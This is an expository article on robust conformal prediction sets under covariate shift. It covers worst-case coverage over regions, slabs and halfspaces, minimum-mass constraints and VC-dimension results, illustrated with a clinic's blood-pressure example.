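# Slabs, halfspaces and other families of covariate shift in robust prediction sets

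## Prediction sets, covariate shift and what a family of shifts is

A prediction set is a set of outcomes that a statistical procedure returns for an input instead of a single guess. The probability that the set contains the true outcome is its coverage. The target coverage is 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%. A doctor who tells a patient that their blood pressure has a 95% probability of falling by 10 to 15 mmHg is giving a prediction set in the form of an interval, with a target coverage of 95%. For an image classifier, the set might hold three labels out of a thousand.

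The usual coverage guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same population as the data used to build the prediction set. This often fails, for example when a clinic's patients grow older or another hospital starts using the model. A robust prediction set keeps its coverage under a collection of such changes, and building one starts with deciding which changes to include.

### Split conformal prediction

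Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s to put prediction sets around the output of any model, without assumptions about the form of the data. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) describe in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The analyst divides the data in two and fits a model on one part. The model gives a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is large when the outcome y fits the model's prediction at x badly. For a numerical outcome, the simplest score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the prediction.

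The analyst does not use the other part of the data, the calibration data, for fitting. She computes the score of each of its n points, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and uses the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set at a new input x consists of every y with s(x, y) at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 7 mmHg, the interval for every new patient is f(x) ± 7.

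Coverage follows from exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration points and the new point are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Under exchangeability, if there are no ties, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is combined with the 99 calibration scores. The true outcome lies in the set exactly when this rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. This holds even if the model is poor; its large errors lead to a large threshold and wide intervals, but coverage is still 90%. In general, without ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

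The 90% is an average over calibration samples as well as over new patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for a single sample of 99, the coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.9 and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A clinic that calibrates once may therefore get 87% or 93% coverage. With 9,999 calibration patients the standard deviation drops to 0.3 points, so more data fixes this problem, though it does not fix uneven coverage.

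### Coverage on average and coverage at a given input

The guarantee above is one of marginal coverage: it holds on average over all the inputs that might arrive. Conditional coverage is the stronger requirement that P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) be at least 1 − α at every input x, or at every x outside a set of probability zero. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, bring out the difference with the doctor's statement about blood pressure. Marginal coverage of 95% is compatible with statements that are never right for patients under 25, provided that higher coverage among older patients makes up for it. (The arithmetic limits the damage a little, since a group with no coverage at all can make up at most 5% of the patients.)

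Suppose, as a running example, that 80% of a clinic's patients are under 65 and 20% are older. The model's absolute error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 mmHg for younger patients and between 0 and 20 mmHg for older ones, regardless of the other features in x. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold for 90% coverage approaches 10 mmHg. The interval f(x) ± 10 covers every younger patient and half of the older ones, so overall coverage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as the marginal guarantee requires.

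### What covariate shift does to coverage

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs X while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. If P_X is the old input distribution and Q_X the new one, the density ratio w(x) = dQ_X/dP_X(x) is the factor by which inputs at x have become more or less common. This ratio exists only if the new distribution puts no mass where the old one had none.

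Suppose the share of the clinic's patients who are over 65 rises to half. The density ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a younger patient and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for an older one. Each patient's prospects and the quality of the model's predictions for them are unchanged, but coverage falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. In general, coverage is 1 − p/2 when a share p of the patients is older, so it falls to 50% if every patient is over 65. The argument from ranks fails at its first step because the new patient's score now tends to be larger than the calibration scores, so its rank among them is no longer uniform.

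The same happens with real data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five inputs. They set a 90% coverage target and split the data at random 5,000 times. Coverage averaged 90.2% on test points from the original distribution, but 82.2% when they resampled the test points to change the distribution of two inputs. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, ran a similar test on nine regression datasets with a 95% target. They shifted the inputs along the direction in which they already varied most, and found frequent and sometimes gross failures even for small shifts. The researchers created these shifts by reweighting, so the size of the losses depends on the shifts they chose. The second experiment is perhaps more worrying, because drift along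 the main direction of existing variation is a very ordinary kind of change.

An analyst who knows w can restore coverage by weighting the calibration scores with it, but in many applications the inputs that w describes have not yet arrived. The assumption that only the distribution of X changes is also open to doubt. Cauchois and colleagues cite the statistician Michael Jordan's argument that shifts in X alone are in practice no more plausible than other shifts, especially where unobserved factors influence both X and Y. If the clinic's older patients began to take a new drug that x does not record, the distribution of Y given X would change too, and a guarantee against covariate shift would not apply.

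### Families of shifts and worst-case coverage

Where w is unknown, one can ask for coverage under many possible changes at once. A family of shifts is a set 𝒬 of distributions, and the requirement on the prediction set C is

Q(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for every Q in 𝒬.

The simplest shifts in such a family are region restrictions, which keep only the inputs in a region R of input space and leave the distribution of Y given X unchanged. The resulting distribution Q_R has density ratio w = 1/P(X ∈ R) inside R and w = 0 outside. Restricting the clinic to patients over 65, for example, gives w = 5 for those patients and w = 0 for the others.

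Cauchois and colleagues build their families from restrictions of this kind. They reason that variation within the present data suggests how much variation to expect later, and they see no reason why future data should not differ from the validation data as much as one region of it already differs from the whole. This is sensible, but it limits the family to reweightings of inputs that have already occurred.

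Very small regions cause trouble, since a region with 1% of the population holds about one of 99 calibration points. Families of regions therefore come with a minimum mass δ, the smallest share of the original population that a region may hold and still count. It also caps the density ratio of any restriction at 1/δ. For a collection ℛ of regions, the worst-case coverage of a prediction set C is

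WC(C, ℛ, δ) is the infimum of P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ R) over all R in ℛ with P(X ∈ R) ≥ δ.

Robustness over the family means that WC(C, ℛ, δ) is at least 1 − α.

The worst-case coverage depends strongly on both ℛ and δ. If ℛ contains every region and the clinic's threshold stays at 10 mmHg, then with δ = 1 only the whole population qualifies, and the worst-case coverage is the marginal 90%. With δ = 0.5, the worst region contains all the older patients and enough younger ones to make up half the population, so its coverage is (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3)/0.5 = 80%. The worst-case coverage falls to 60% at δ = 0.25 and is 50% for δ of 0.2 or less. If ℛ instead contains only regions that depend on a feature unrelated to age, the worst-case coverage is 90% at every δ, which hides the low coverage among older patients. The collections used in practice, such as slabs between two parallel hyperplanes, halfspaces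 and balls, fall between these extremes.

### From groups to mixtures

A guarantee on a few groups protects against more shifts than the groups themselves. Let R₁, …, R_K be disjoint groups, and suppose that coverage is at least 1 − α on each. A mixture of the groups gives group k some new share π_k, with the shares adding up to 1, and leaves the distribution inside each group as it was. Coverage under the mixture is

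π₁ · P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ R₁) + … + π_K · P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ R_K).

If every group has coverage of at least 1 − α, so does every mixture of the groups, because its coverage is a weighted average of theirs. The converse also holds, because a mixture can put all its weight on one group. The lowest coverage over all mixtures therefore equals the lowest coverage over the groups.

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, use the same one-line argument for subpopulation shift, in which training and test data are mixtures of the same subpopulations in different proportions. Their subpopulations may overlap and may differ in the distribution of Y given X, because the averaging step needs neither disjoint groups nor covariate shift. The argument also applies to region restrictions, so a set that is robust over ℛ is also robust over every mixture of the distributions Q_R,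 a much larger family than the one the analyst specified.

The argument does not cover shifts within a group. Suppose coverage among patients over 65 is 90% on average but only 60% among those over 85. Coverage at a clinic that takes in many more patients over 85 will fall short of the target, and no mixture of the "under 65" and "over 65" groups describes this shift. Existing methods for data from several sources often assume that the test inputs are a mixture of the sources. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) drops this assumption and requires only that the test distribution have no mass where all of the sources have none.

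### Every reweighting at once

Finer and finer groups lead to a limit, in which the weight may change freely from one input to the next. Coverage under all such reweightings turns out to be the same thing as conditional coverage. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives the one-sided version. Coverage is at least 1 − α at almost every x exactly when every bounded, non-negative weight function w with a positive mean satisfies

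E[w(X) · 1{Y ∈ C(X)}] / E[w(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is the coverage after reweighting the inputs by w.

To prove this, let c(x) be the coverage at x. Coverage after reweighting is a weighted average of c(x), so if c(x) is at least 1 − α everywhere, then the average is too. Conversely, suppose c(x) is below 1 − α on some set A of positive probability. Let w be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. Then the weighted average is below 1 − α, so the inequality fails.

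The weight in the second half of the proof is a region restriction, so restrictions to arbitrary regions, with no minimum mass, are as demanding as all reweightings. Only δ and the limits on ℛ make a family of regions easier to satisfy. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) build on this equivalence by requiring the condition, in its two-sided form, only for weights in a chosen class. If the class contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage; richer classes move it towards conditional coverage. With continuous inputs, no procedure can guarantee conditional coverage for all distributions unless its intervals have infinite expected length, so an analyst has to choose a more limited class.

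### One threshold or many

A family of shifts that is too small may omit the shift that occurs, while one that is too large makes the prediction set conservative, meaning wider than the actual shift requires. The choice between a single threshold for all inputs and one that varies with x affects the width at least as much as the choice of family.

Cauchois and colleagues keep a single threshold because they want to validate an existing model without altering it. Raising the threshold never lowers coverage in any region, so they need only find the smallest threshold at which worst-case coverage reaches 1 − α. For the clinic, robustness to every mixture of the two age groups requires 90% coverage among older patients, which takes a threshold of 18 mmHg. All patients then receive intervals 80% wider than before, and overall coverage is 98% if the population never changes.

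With a separate threshold for each group, the half-width is 9 mmHg for younger patients and 18 mmHg for older ones. The guarantee is the same, and the average half-width in the original population is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 18 = 10.8 mmHg, compared with 10 mmHg for the non-robust set. Most of the width that robustness seemed to add in this example therefore came from using one threshold for both groups.

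A single threshold can give intervals of different widths if the score divides the error by an estimate of its typical size at x, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. If this estimate is twice as large for older patients, one threshold on the score reproduces the half-widths of 9 and 18. Using separate thresholds requires that x identify the group. Yang and Jin consider cases where it does not, such as a patient record from an unknown hospital, and take the union of the sets that the individual sources would give. When the sources share one score, this is the same as applying their largest threshold to everyone.

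Varying the threshold by group also leaves less data for setting each one. About 20 of the clinic's 99 calibration patients are over 65, and their threshold is the 19th smallest of 20 errors. Coverage for older patients has a standard deviation of about six percentage points between calibration samples, twice the figure when all 99 patients are used. A group with fewer than nine calibration patients gets an infinite threshold at the 90% level.

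## Every region above a minimum size

Separate thresholds for named groups protect only the groups that the analyst names. To protect the others too, she can let the collection ℛ contain every region of input space with mass at least δ. Barber and colleagues study this family, the largest that region restrictions allow. They say that a method has approximate conditional coverage if its worst-case coverage over all these regions is at least 1 − α for every distribution of the data. (The regions must be measurable, meaning that they have well-defined probabilities, but any region met in practice is.) With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the doctor's statements must be right at least 95% of the time in any subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, whatever combination of features defines it.

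### The αδ route

Any method with marginal coverage can meet this requirement by aiming higher. Marginal miscoverage of at most αδ is enough, because for any region R of mass at least δ,

P(Y ∉ C(X) | X ∈ R) = P(Y ∉ C(X) and X ∈ R) / P(X ∈ R) ≤ P(Y ∉ C(X)) / δ ≤ αδ/δ = α.

The first inequality allows for the worst possibility, that every miss in the whole population falls inside R.

For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, αδ = 0.005, so the analyst needs 99.5% sets to guarantee 95% coverage in every region that holds at least a tenth of the population. If the errors are normally distributed, the half-width grows by 43%, from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations. With δ = 0.01 she needs 99.95% sets, which are 78% wider than 95% sets. Heavier tails make the increase larger. Split conformal prediction needs at least 199 calibration points for a finite threshold at the 99.5% level, and at least 1,999 at the 99.95%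 level.

In the clinic, where α = 0.1, choosing δ = 0.2 allows misses for 2% of all patients. The threshold is then 18 mmHg, the same as for 90% coverage among the older patients, because all the misses occur among them and they make up exactly a fifth of the population. With δ = 0.01 the threshold rises to 19.9 mmHg. This is more than the clinic needs, since 18 mmHg already gives at least 90% coverage at every input, but the analyst cannot rule out from the data that the misses cluster in some 1% of patients.

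The same division by δ limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. By Markov's inequality, a set with marginal miscoverage αδ has miscoverage above α at no more than a share δ of inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives bounds of this kind for any conformal method. It also derives a tighter, model-dependent bound from Cantelli's inequality, which also uses the variance of coverage across inputs. For example, if miscoverage averages 5%, Markov's inequality allows up to half of inputs to have miscoverage of 10% or more. If the standard deviation of miscoverage across inputs is known to be two percentage points, Cantelli's inequality lowers that limit to 14% of inputs.

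### Why no method does essentially better

The αδ route makes every set wider without finding out where the model does badly. Barber and colleagues prove that, for the family of all regions, a method that finds those places and widens the sets only there cannot do much better.

Their benchmark is an oracle that knows the distribution P. Let L_P(1 − t) be the smallest average length of any prediction set with marginal coverage 1 − t under P. Their Theorem 2 concerns any method with approximate conditional coverage under all distributions. If no single input value has positive probability under P, the method's average length under P is at least

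the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L_P(1 − cαδ).

At c = 1 this is L_P(1 − αδ), the length of the best set with marginal coverage 1 − αδ. Smaller values of c correspond to a randomised version of the αδ route, which computes a set with marginal coverage 1 − cαδ, returns it with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and otherwise returns the empty set. This procedure satisfies the definition, so the lower bound has to allow for it, even though an empty interval would be useless to a patient. With normal errors, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the minimum is at c = 1, so randomising does not help and the bound is the length of the best 99.5% interval.

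The proof rests on a lemma about sets of input–outcome pairs. If a method has coverage of at least 1 − α on every region of inputs with mass at least δ, under every distribution, then it also has that coverage on every set B of input–outcome pairs with mass at least δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the difference between coverage on regions of inputs and coverage on sets of pairs with outcomes equal to f(x) plus standard normal noise. The interval f(x) ± 1.96 has 95% coverage at every x, and so in every region. But if B contains only pairs whose outcome is more than 1.96 away from f(x), which make up 5% of the population, coverage on B is zero.

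The proof of the lemma replaces the population with a very long list of M patients drawn from it, then draws the calibration patients and the new patient from this list with replacement. Unless some patient is drawn twice, the data are indistinguishable from draws from the original population. The probability of a repeat is at most n(n + 1)/(2M), which is 0.05% for 1,000 calibration patients and a list of a billion. The method must therefore have almost the same coverage on B whether the patients come from the list or the population. No two patients on the list share the same x, so the inputs of the listed patients in B form a region of isolated points, and a listed patient's input is in that region exactly when she belongs to B. The guarantee for regions holds for any distribution, including draws from the list, so it extends to B.

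The lower bound on length is easiest to prove for a set C that does not depend on the calibration data. If its misses had total probability above αδ, one could choose a region B of mass δ that contains as many of them as fit, and miscoverage on B would exceed α. So the marginal miscoverage of C is at most αδ, and its average length is at least L_P(1 − αδ). A set that varies with the calibration data acts like a randomised set, and c accounts for this.

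The theorem compares methods with an oracle, and a real method may produce even wider sets. The word "essentially" is still fair, because split conformal prediction approaches the oracle's length when the model is accurate and the noise has a simple form. Adding calibration points does not lower the bound, which stays at the 99.5% level for δ = 0.1.

As δ goes to zero, the requirement becomes conditional coverage and the bound allows only useless sets. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof of this limit in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. If a value x₀ has probability zero, changing the distribution of Y there does not change the distribution of the calibration data. The data therefore contain no information about which outcomes are plausible at x₀, and the method has to allow for all of them. This is why the expected length is infinite for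 numerical outcomes. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, continuous inputs and a 90% target, the set at x₀ must contain at least 900 labels on average, which is no better than returning all the labels 90% of the time and none otherwise.

A seemingly weaker requirement allows miscoverage to exceed α, but only at a share δ of the inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave it as an exercise to show that this is nearly equivalent to approximate conditional coverage. If approximate conditional coverage holds, the inputs with miscoverage above α cannot make up a share δ, since together they would form a region that violates it. Conversely, if at most 1% of inputs have miscoverage above 5%, a region with 20% of the population has miscoverage of at most (0.01 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.05)/0.2 = 9.75%. This requirement therefore has the same difficulty.

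### δ as a cap on the density ratio

The minimum mass can also be read as a minimum subpopulation size, which makes it easier to choose. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) train models to perform well on every subpopulation above a given size, without knowing what the subpopulations are. A distribution Q of inputs is a subpopulation of share δ if P_X = δQ + (1 − δ)Q′ for some other distribution Q′. Such a Q′ exists exactly when the density ratio of Q to P_X is at most 1/δ, because otherwise Q′ would need negative probabilities.

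These subpopulations include the restrictions to regions of mass at least δ, and many softer reweightings besides. With continuous inputs, the worst case is the same for both. Let m(x) be the miscoverage at x, and suppose for the moment that it is known. Miscoverage after reweighting is E[w(X)m(X)], where w lies between 0 and 1/δ and has mean 1. To make it as large as possible, give the maximum weight 1/δ to the inputs with the highest m(x) until the weights use up the budget, which happens when these inputs have mass δ. Call this region R* and let q be the cut-off, so that m ≥ q inside R* and m ≤ q outside. For any other permitted w,

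E[w(X)m(X)] − E[m(X) | X ∈ R*] = E[(w(X) − 1{X ∈ R*}/δ) · (m(X) − q)] ≤ 0.

The equality holds because both weights have mean 1, so subtracting q changes nothing. Inside R* the first factor is at most zero and the second is at least zero, and outside R* the signs reverse. The worst reweighting therefore averages miscoverage over the worst δ share of inputs. In finance, this kind of average is called conditional value at risk.

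An analyst can thus choose δ by asking how many times more common any kind of patient might become. In the earlier example, the clinic's older patients became 2.5 times more common, so δ = 0.4 is small enough to include that shift. At the original threshold of 10 mmHg, the worst region of mass 0.4 consists of all the older patients and an equal number of younger ones. Coverage there is 75%, the same as under the actual shift.

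If the weights could depend on Y as well as X, the worst case would be an average over the worst δ share of input–outcome pairs. At δ = 0.1, the worst X-only reweighting reduces the clinic's coverage to 50%, while the worst joint reweighting puts all its weight on the misses and reduces coverage to zero. Duchi and colleagues show that the joint version is more pessimistic unless x determines y. The αδ route protects against the joint version. The lemma behind Theorem 2 explains why a method without assumptions cannot protect against the X-only version alone, because with continuous inputs, m(x) is unknown and each x occurs only once in the data. Duchi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the expected loss changes smoothly with x. The alternative is to protect fewer regions without assuming anything about the distribution.

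### Fewer regions and the VC dimension

A patient probably cares much more about coverage among similar patients than about coverage on scattered, isolated points. Barber and colleagues therefore define restricted conditional coverage, which applies the same requirement to a chosen collection ℛ of regions. They assume that ℛ contains the whole input space, so the requirement always includes marginal coverage.

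The important property of ℛ is how freely its regions can pick out points, which the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. A collection of regions shatters a set of points if, for every subset of them, some region contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the collection shatters.

A straight line can separate any subset of three points in the plane from the rest, provided the three are not collinear, so halfspaces in the plane shatter three points. They cannot shatter four. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. The VC dimension of halfspaces in the plane is therefore 3. It is also 3 for discs, and in d dimensions it is d + 1 for both halfspaces and balls.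 Intersections of k halfspaces have a VC dimension of order kd log k, so slabs, which are intersections of two halfspaces, have a VC dimension of order d. The collection of all regions shatters any finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite.

If ℛ has a low VC dimension v, it can cut out at most (en/v)^v different subsets of n calibration points, where e ≈ 2.718. For halfspaces with 10 inputs and 1,000 points, this limit is about 2 × 10²⁶, compared with about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets. Having fewer subsets makes the observed coverage more likely to be close to the true coverage in all the regions at once.

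### A threshold from the worst region around each input

For any collection ℛ, Barber and colleagues give a variant of split conformal prediction with restricted conditional coverage. It has three steps, where n is now the number of calibration points:

1. Count the calibration points N(R) in each region R, and keep the regions with N(R) ≥ δn(1 − √(2 log n/(δn))).
2. In each region kept, find the score in position ⌈(1 − α + 1/n)(N(R) + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest.
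3. At a new input x, use the largest of these scores over all the regions that contain x as the threshold.

The cut-off in the first step is below δn, so that a region of true mass δ is rarely excluded because of an unlucky sample. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the cut-off is 63 points. A region R of mass at least δ is excluded with probability at most 1/n. If R is kept, the threshold at any x in R is at least R's quantile, and by the usual rank argument a new score in R exceeds that quantile with probability at most α − 1/n. Total miscoverage in R is therefore at most 1/n + α − 1/n = α. The paper's Theorem 3 states this result for any ℛ, however rich.

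Taking the largest quantile widens the intervals somewhat, even with unlimited data. Let ℛ consist of the clinic's two age groups and the whole population. The 90% quantiles are 9 mmHg for younger patients, 18 for older patients and 10 for the whole population. Older patients get 18, but younger ones get 10 instead of 9 because they also belong to the whole population. The average half-width is 11.6 mmHg, compared with 10.8 for separate group thresholds.

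A worse problem is that a small δ can make every interval infinite. With 1,000 calibration points, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.04, the cut-off is 17 points, which is too few for a finite 95% threshold. If ℛ contains all balls, every x has a ball around it that holds exactly 17 points, so its interval is infinite.

The other difficulty is computation, since the third step must search all the regions that contain x and repeat the search for each new input. Barber and colleagues expect simple shapes such as balls to allow shortcuts, but they leave this open and describe computation as a serious challenge for nearly any class. Later work offers more practical algorithms for slabs and halfspaces, and exact coverage for finite lists of groups.

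### How many inputs the data can support

Two further theorems describe when restricting the family makes the sets narrower, and Theorem 5 gives the favourable case. It compares the computed interval with that of an oracle that uses the same fitted model but the true quantile of the scores in every region. Like the method itself, the oracle takes the largest quantile over the regions of mass at least δ that contain x. If the VC dimension v of ℛ is at most a constant times δn/log²n, then with probability at least 1 − 1/n the computed interval lies between two such oracle intervals with slightly different values of α and δ. The change in α is of order √(v log²n/(δn)) and the change in δ is of order √(v log²n/n), so both vanish as the calibration data grow.

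If the noise is symmetric, most likely to be near zero and identically distributed at every x, and the model converges to the true mean, the intervals approach the narrowest that an oracle could give, so robustness over halfspaces adds no width in the limit. Robustness over all regions still requires raising the coverage level from 95% to 99.5% here.

Theorem 4 covers the opposite case. It uses a stricter version of the VC dimension, the largest m such that ℛ shatters almost every set of m points, not just one. If this almost-everywhere VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, the lower bound on length is the same as for all regions. For halfspaces and balls the dimension is again d + 1, so the condition holds when d ≥ 2n + 1.

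The number 2n + 2 comes from shortening the list in the earlier proof from M patients to n + 1 from B and n + 1 from outside it. A region in ℛ then only has to separate these 2n + 2 points, which is possible for almost every draw if ℛ shatters almost every set of that size. Given this short list, the n + 1 data points are exchangeable but not independent, because patients are drawn from it without replacement. Theorem 4 therefore applies to methods whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data, which is a stronger condition than coverage for independent draws. Split conformal methods, including the variant above, satisfy it. For methods whose coverage is guaranteed only for independent draws, Barber and colleagues can prove the result only when the almost-everywhere VC dimension is much larger than n².

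Suppose a model is already fitted and there are 1,000 calibration points, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. With 2,048 inputs, a common number of features in image classification, halfspaces have an almost-everywhere VC dimension of 2,049. This exceeds 2n + 2 = 2,002, so Theorem 4 applies, and requiring coverage only in halfspaces brings no gain over requiring it in all regions.

Halfspaces in 2,048 dimensions shatter the 1,000 calibration points together with the new input, so for every x some halfspace contains x and exactly the 63 calibration points with the highest scores. The required position among those 63 scores is the 61st, which is the third-largest score of all. Every input therefore gets the same threshold, the 998th smallest of the 1,000 scores, and marginal coverage is 99.7%. The simpler αδ method gives a narrower set, because it uses the 996th smallest score, with coverage of 99.5%.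 The algorithm starts giving every input the same threshold once there are as many dimensions as calibration points, well before Theorem 4 applies.

With 10 inputs the VC dimension is 11, far below 2,002, so Theorem 4 does not rule out narrower sets. But Theorem 5 does not guarantee them either, since log²(1,000) is about 48, which makes δn/log²n only 2.1, and the theorem's constants are unspecified. If the constant in its condition were 1, the condition would hold from about 9,200 calibration points for 10 inputs, and from about 4.9 million for 2,048. The coverage guarantee holds in any case, but the analyst has to compute the width. She should expect some excess width, because among so many halfspaces a few will contain several of the highest scores by chance, even if the scores are unrelated to x.

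Some dependence on the VC dimension is unavoidable. Duchi reports a lower bound by Areces and colleagues for methods that set a threshold as a function of x. For any class of weights with values ±1 and VC dimension v, there is a distribution under which, with constant probability, the error in weighted coverage is at least a constant times √(vα(1 − α)/n). If v doubles, keeping this bound fixed takes twice as much calibration data.

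The analyst can lower v by letting the regions depend on only a few features, while the model still uses all of them. Halfspaces in two chosen features have a VC dimension of 3, so the condition in Theorem 5, again with a constant of 1, holds with about 1,650 or more calibration points. But coverage may fail under shifts in the other features.

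## Slabs

To define a slab, the analyst picks a direction v, which gives each feature a weight, and two limits a and b. The slab consists of the inputs x whose weighted sum v·x satisfies a ≤ v·x ≤ b. If v puts all its weight on age, the patients between 65 and 80 form a slab. If v holds the weights of a risk score, the patients who score between 3 and 5 form one. Multiplying v, a and b by the same positive number doesn't change the slab, so v can always be scaled to length 1. If b exceeds the largest value of v·x, the slab is a halfspace, so protection over slabs includes protection over halfspaces with the same minimum mass.

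*Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) introduced worst-slab coverage as a test metric for classifiers. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois and colleagues use slabs to set the threshold itself. Besides arguing from the variation within present data, they point out that some directions have a special status, such as time in data that span several years, or a protected attribute such as age or sex. They also expect rare subpopulations to have higher nonconformity scores than average, because fitting them well does little to reduce the average error that a model is trained to minimise. A search for slabs with many high scores may find such a subpopulation before anyone has identified it.

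In the clinic example, with a threshold of 10 mmHg and δ = 0.2, the worst slab along the age axis contains exactly the patients over 65, whose coverage is 50%. No region of that size has lower coverage. This depends on the poorly covered patients all being at one end of the axis. Suppose instead that the large errors occur among the youngest tenth and the oldest tenth of patients. The worst region of mass 0.2 combines the two groups and still has 50% coverage, but a slab of that mass can hold only one of the groups and an equal number of its neighbours, which gives 75%. Lowering δ to 0.1 solves the problem here but leaves fewer calibration points in each slab.

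### Smooth shifts as mixtures of slabs

In a future population, some values of v·x will usually have become gradually more common and others less so; the population will rarely be a single slab of the present one. A guarantee over slabs also covers many of these smoother shifts, because they are mixtures of slab restrictions.

Suppose the density ratio w depends on x only through v·x, and rises to a peak as v·x increases and then falls. Any number w ≥ 0 is the length of the interval from 0 to w, so

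w(x) = ∫₀^∞ 1{w(x) > c} dc.

For each level c, let S_c be the set of inputs with w(x) > c. Because w rises and then falls, the values of v·x in this set form an interval, so S_c is a slab. Multiplying both sides by 1{Y ∈ C(X)} and taking expectations gives the coverage under the shifted distribution Q:

Q(Y ∈ C(X)) = ∫₀^∞ P(X ∈ S_c) · P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ S_c) dc.

The factors P(X ∈ S_c) integrate to E[w(X)] = 1, so this is a weighted average of the coverage on the slabs S_c. A coverage guarantee that holds on every slab therefore also holds under Q, just as a guarantee that holds on every group also holds for mixtures of the groups.

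If w is increasing, every S_c is a halfspace, so protection over halfspaces is enough. This covers the shifts that Cauchois and colleagues applied to nine regression datasets, where the weights grew exponentially along one direction. If w has two peaks, some S_c consist of two separate pieces, and the argument fails.

The clinic's change from 20% to 50% older patients is an example of a rising ratio, with w = 0.625 for younger patients and 2.5 for older ones. For c below 0.625, S_c is the whole population, and these levels have total weight 0.625 × 1 = 0.625. For c between 0.625 and 2.5, S_c contains only the patients over 65, and these levels have total weight 1.875 × 0.2 = 0.375. At a threshold of 10 mmHg, coverage is 90% in the original population and 50% among the older patients, so coverage after the change is 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 50% = 75%, which matches the direct calculation.

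The slabs S_c shrink as c rises, and near the peak their mass may be below δ, where the guarantee does not apply directly. It still limits the damage. If v·x has a continuous distribution, the analyst can widen a small S_c until its mass is exactly δ. The wider slab contains misses for at most a share αδ of the population, so S_c does too. Let c* be the level at which the mass of S_c drops below δ, and let M be the peak of w. Then

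miscoverage under Q ≤ α · [∫₀^{c*} P(X ∈ S_c) dc + δ(M − c*)].

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the bound on miscoverage after the clinic's shift is 0.1 × (0.625 + 0.4 × 1.875) = 13.75%, so protection for all slabs with at least 40% of the patients guarantees only 86.25% coverage. Coverage is exactly this low if miscoverage is 20% among patients over 65, zero in the next fifth by age and 10% among the rest. The protection still holds in that case, because no slab along the age axis with at least 40% of the patients has miscoverage above 10%.

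For the family of all regions, δ = 0.4 was small enough for this shift because only the size of the density ratio mattered. For slabs, the shape of w also matters, and full protection requires δ = 0.2. Much less coverage is lost when w has a narrow peak. If w rises linearly from 0 for the youngest patient to 2 at the median age rank and falls linearly back to 0 for the oldest, protection with δ = 0.2 leaves coverage of at least 89.6%. If w is unbounded, M is infinite, but the probability of a miss in S_c is at most P(X ∈ S_c), so using the smaller of αδ and P(X ∈ S_c) at each level keeps the bound finite.

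The same reasoning works for any nested regions, not only halfspaces. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) starts from a rough estimate w₀ of the density ratio and considers the ratios that rise with w₀. The regions where w₀ exceeds a given level then replace the halfspaces. To compute the worst case, the method fits a nondecreasing curve to the risk as a function of w₀.

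### A threshold from sampled directions

The worst slab in a single direction is easy to find, but finding the worst over all directions means minimising a non-convex function of d variables, which becomes intractable when d is large. Cauchois and colleagues therefore draw v from a distribution of directions and require only that, with probability at least 1 − α_v, coverage be at least 1 − α in every slab along v with mass at least δ. Setting α_v = 0 recovers the original requirement. They also suggest that requiring coverage in every direction may be too strict in practice, though computational difficulty is a weak reason to think so.

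Their Algorithm 1 does the following:

1. Draw k directions from a distribution that represents the shifts the analyst considers plausible.
2. In each direction, find the smallest threshold at which every slab with at least δn calibration points has coverage of at least 1 − α.
3. Use the smallest threshold that is sufficient in a share 1 − α_v of the sampled directions.

With 5,000 directions and α_v = 0.05, the result is the 4,750th smallest of the 5,000 thresholds. (The algorithm can also convert this threshold into the radius of a divergence ball, which describes a different family of shifts that the same set withstands.)

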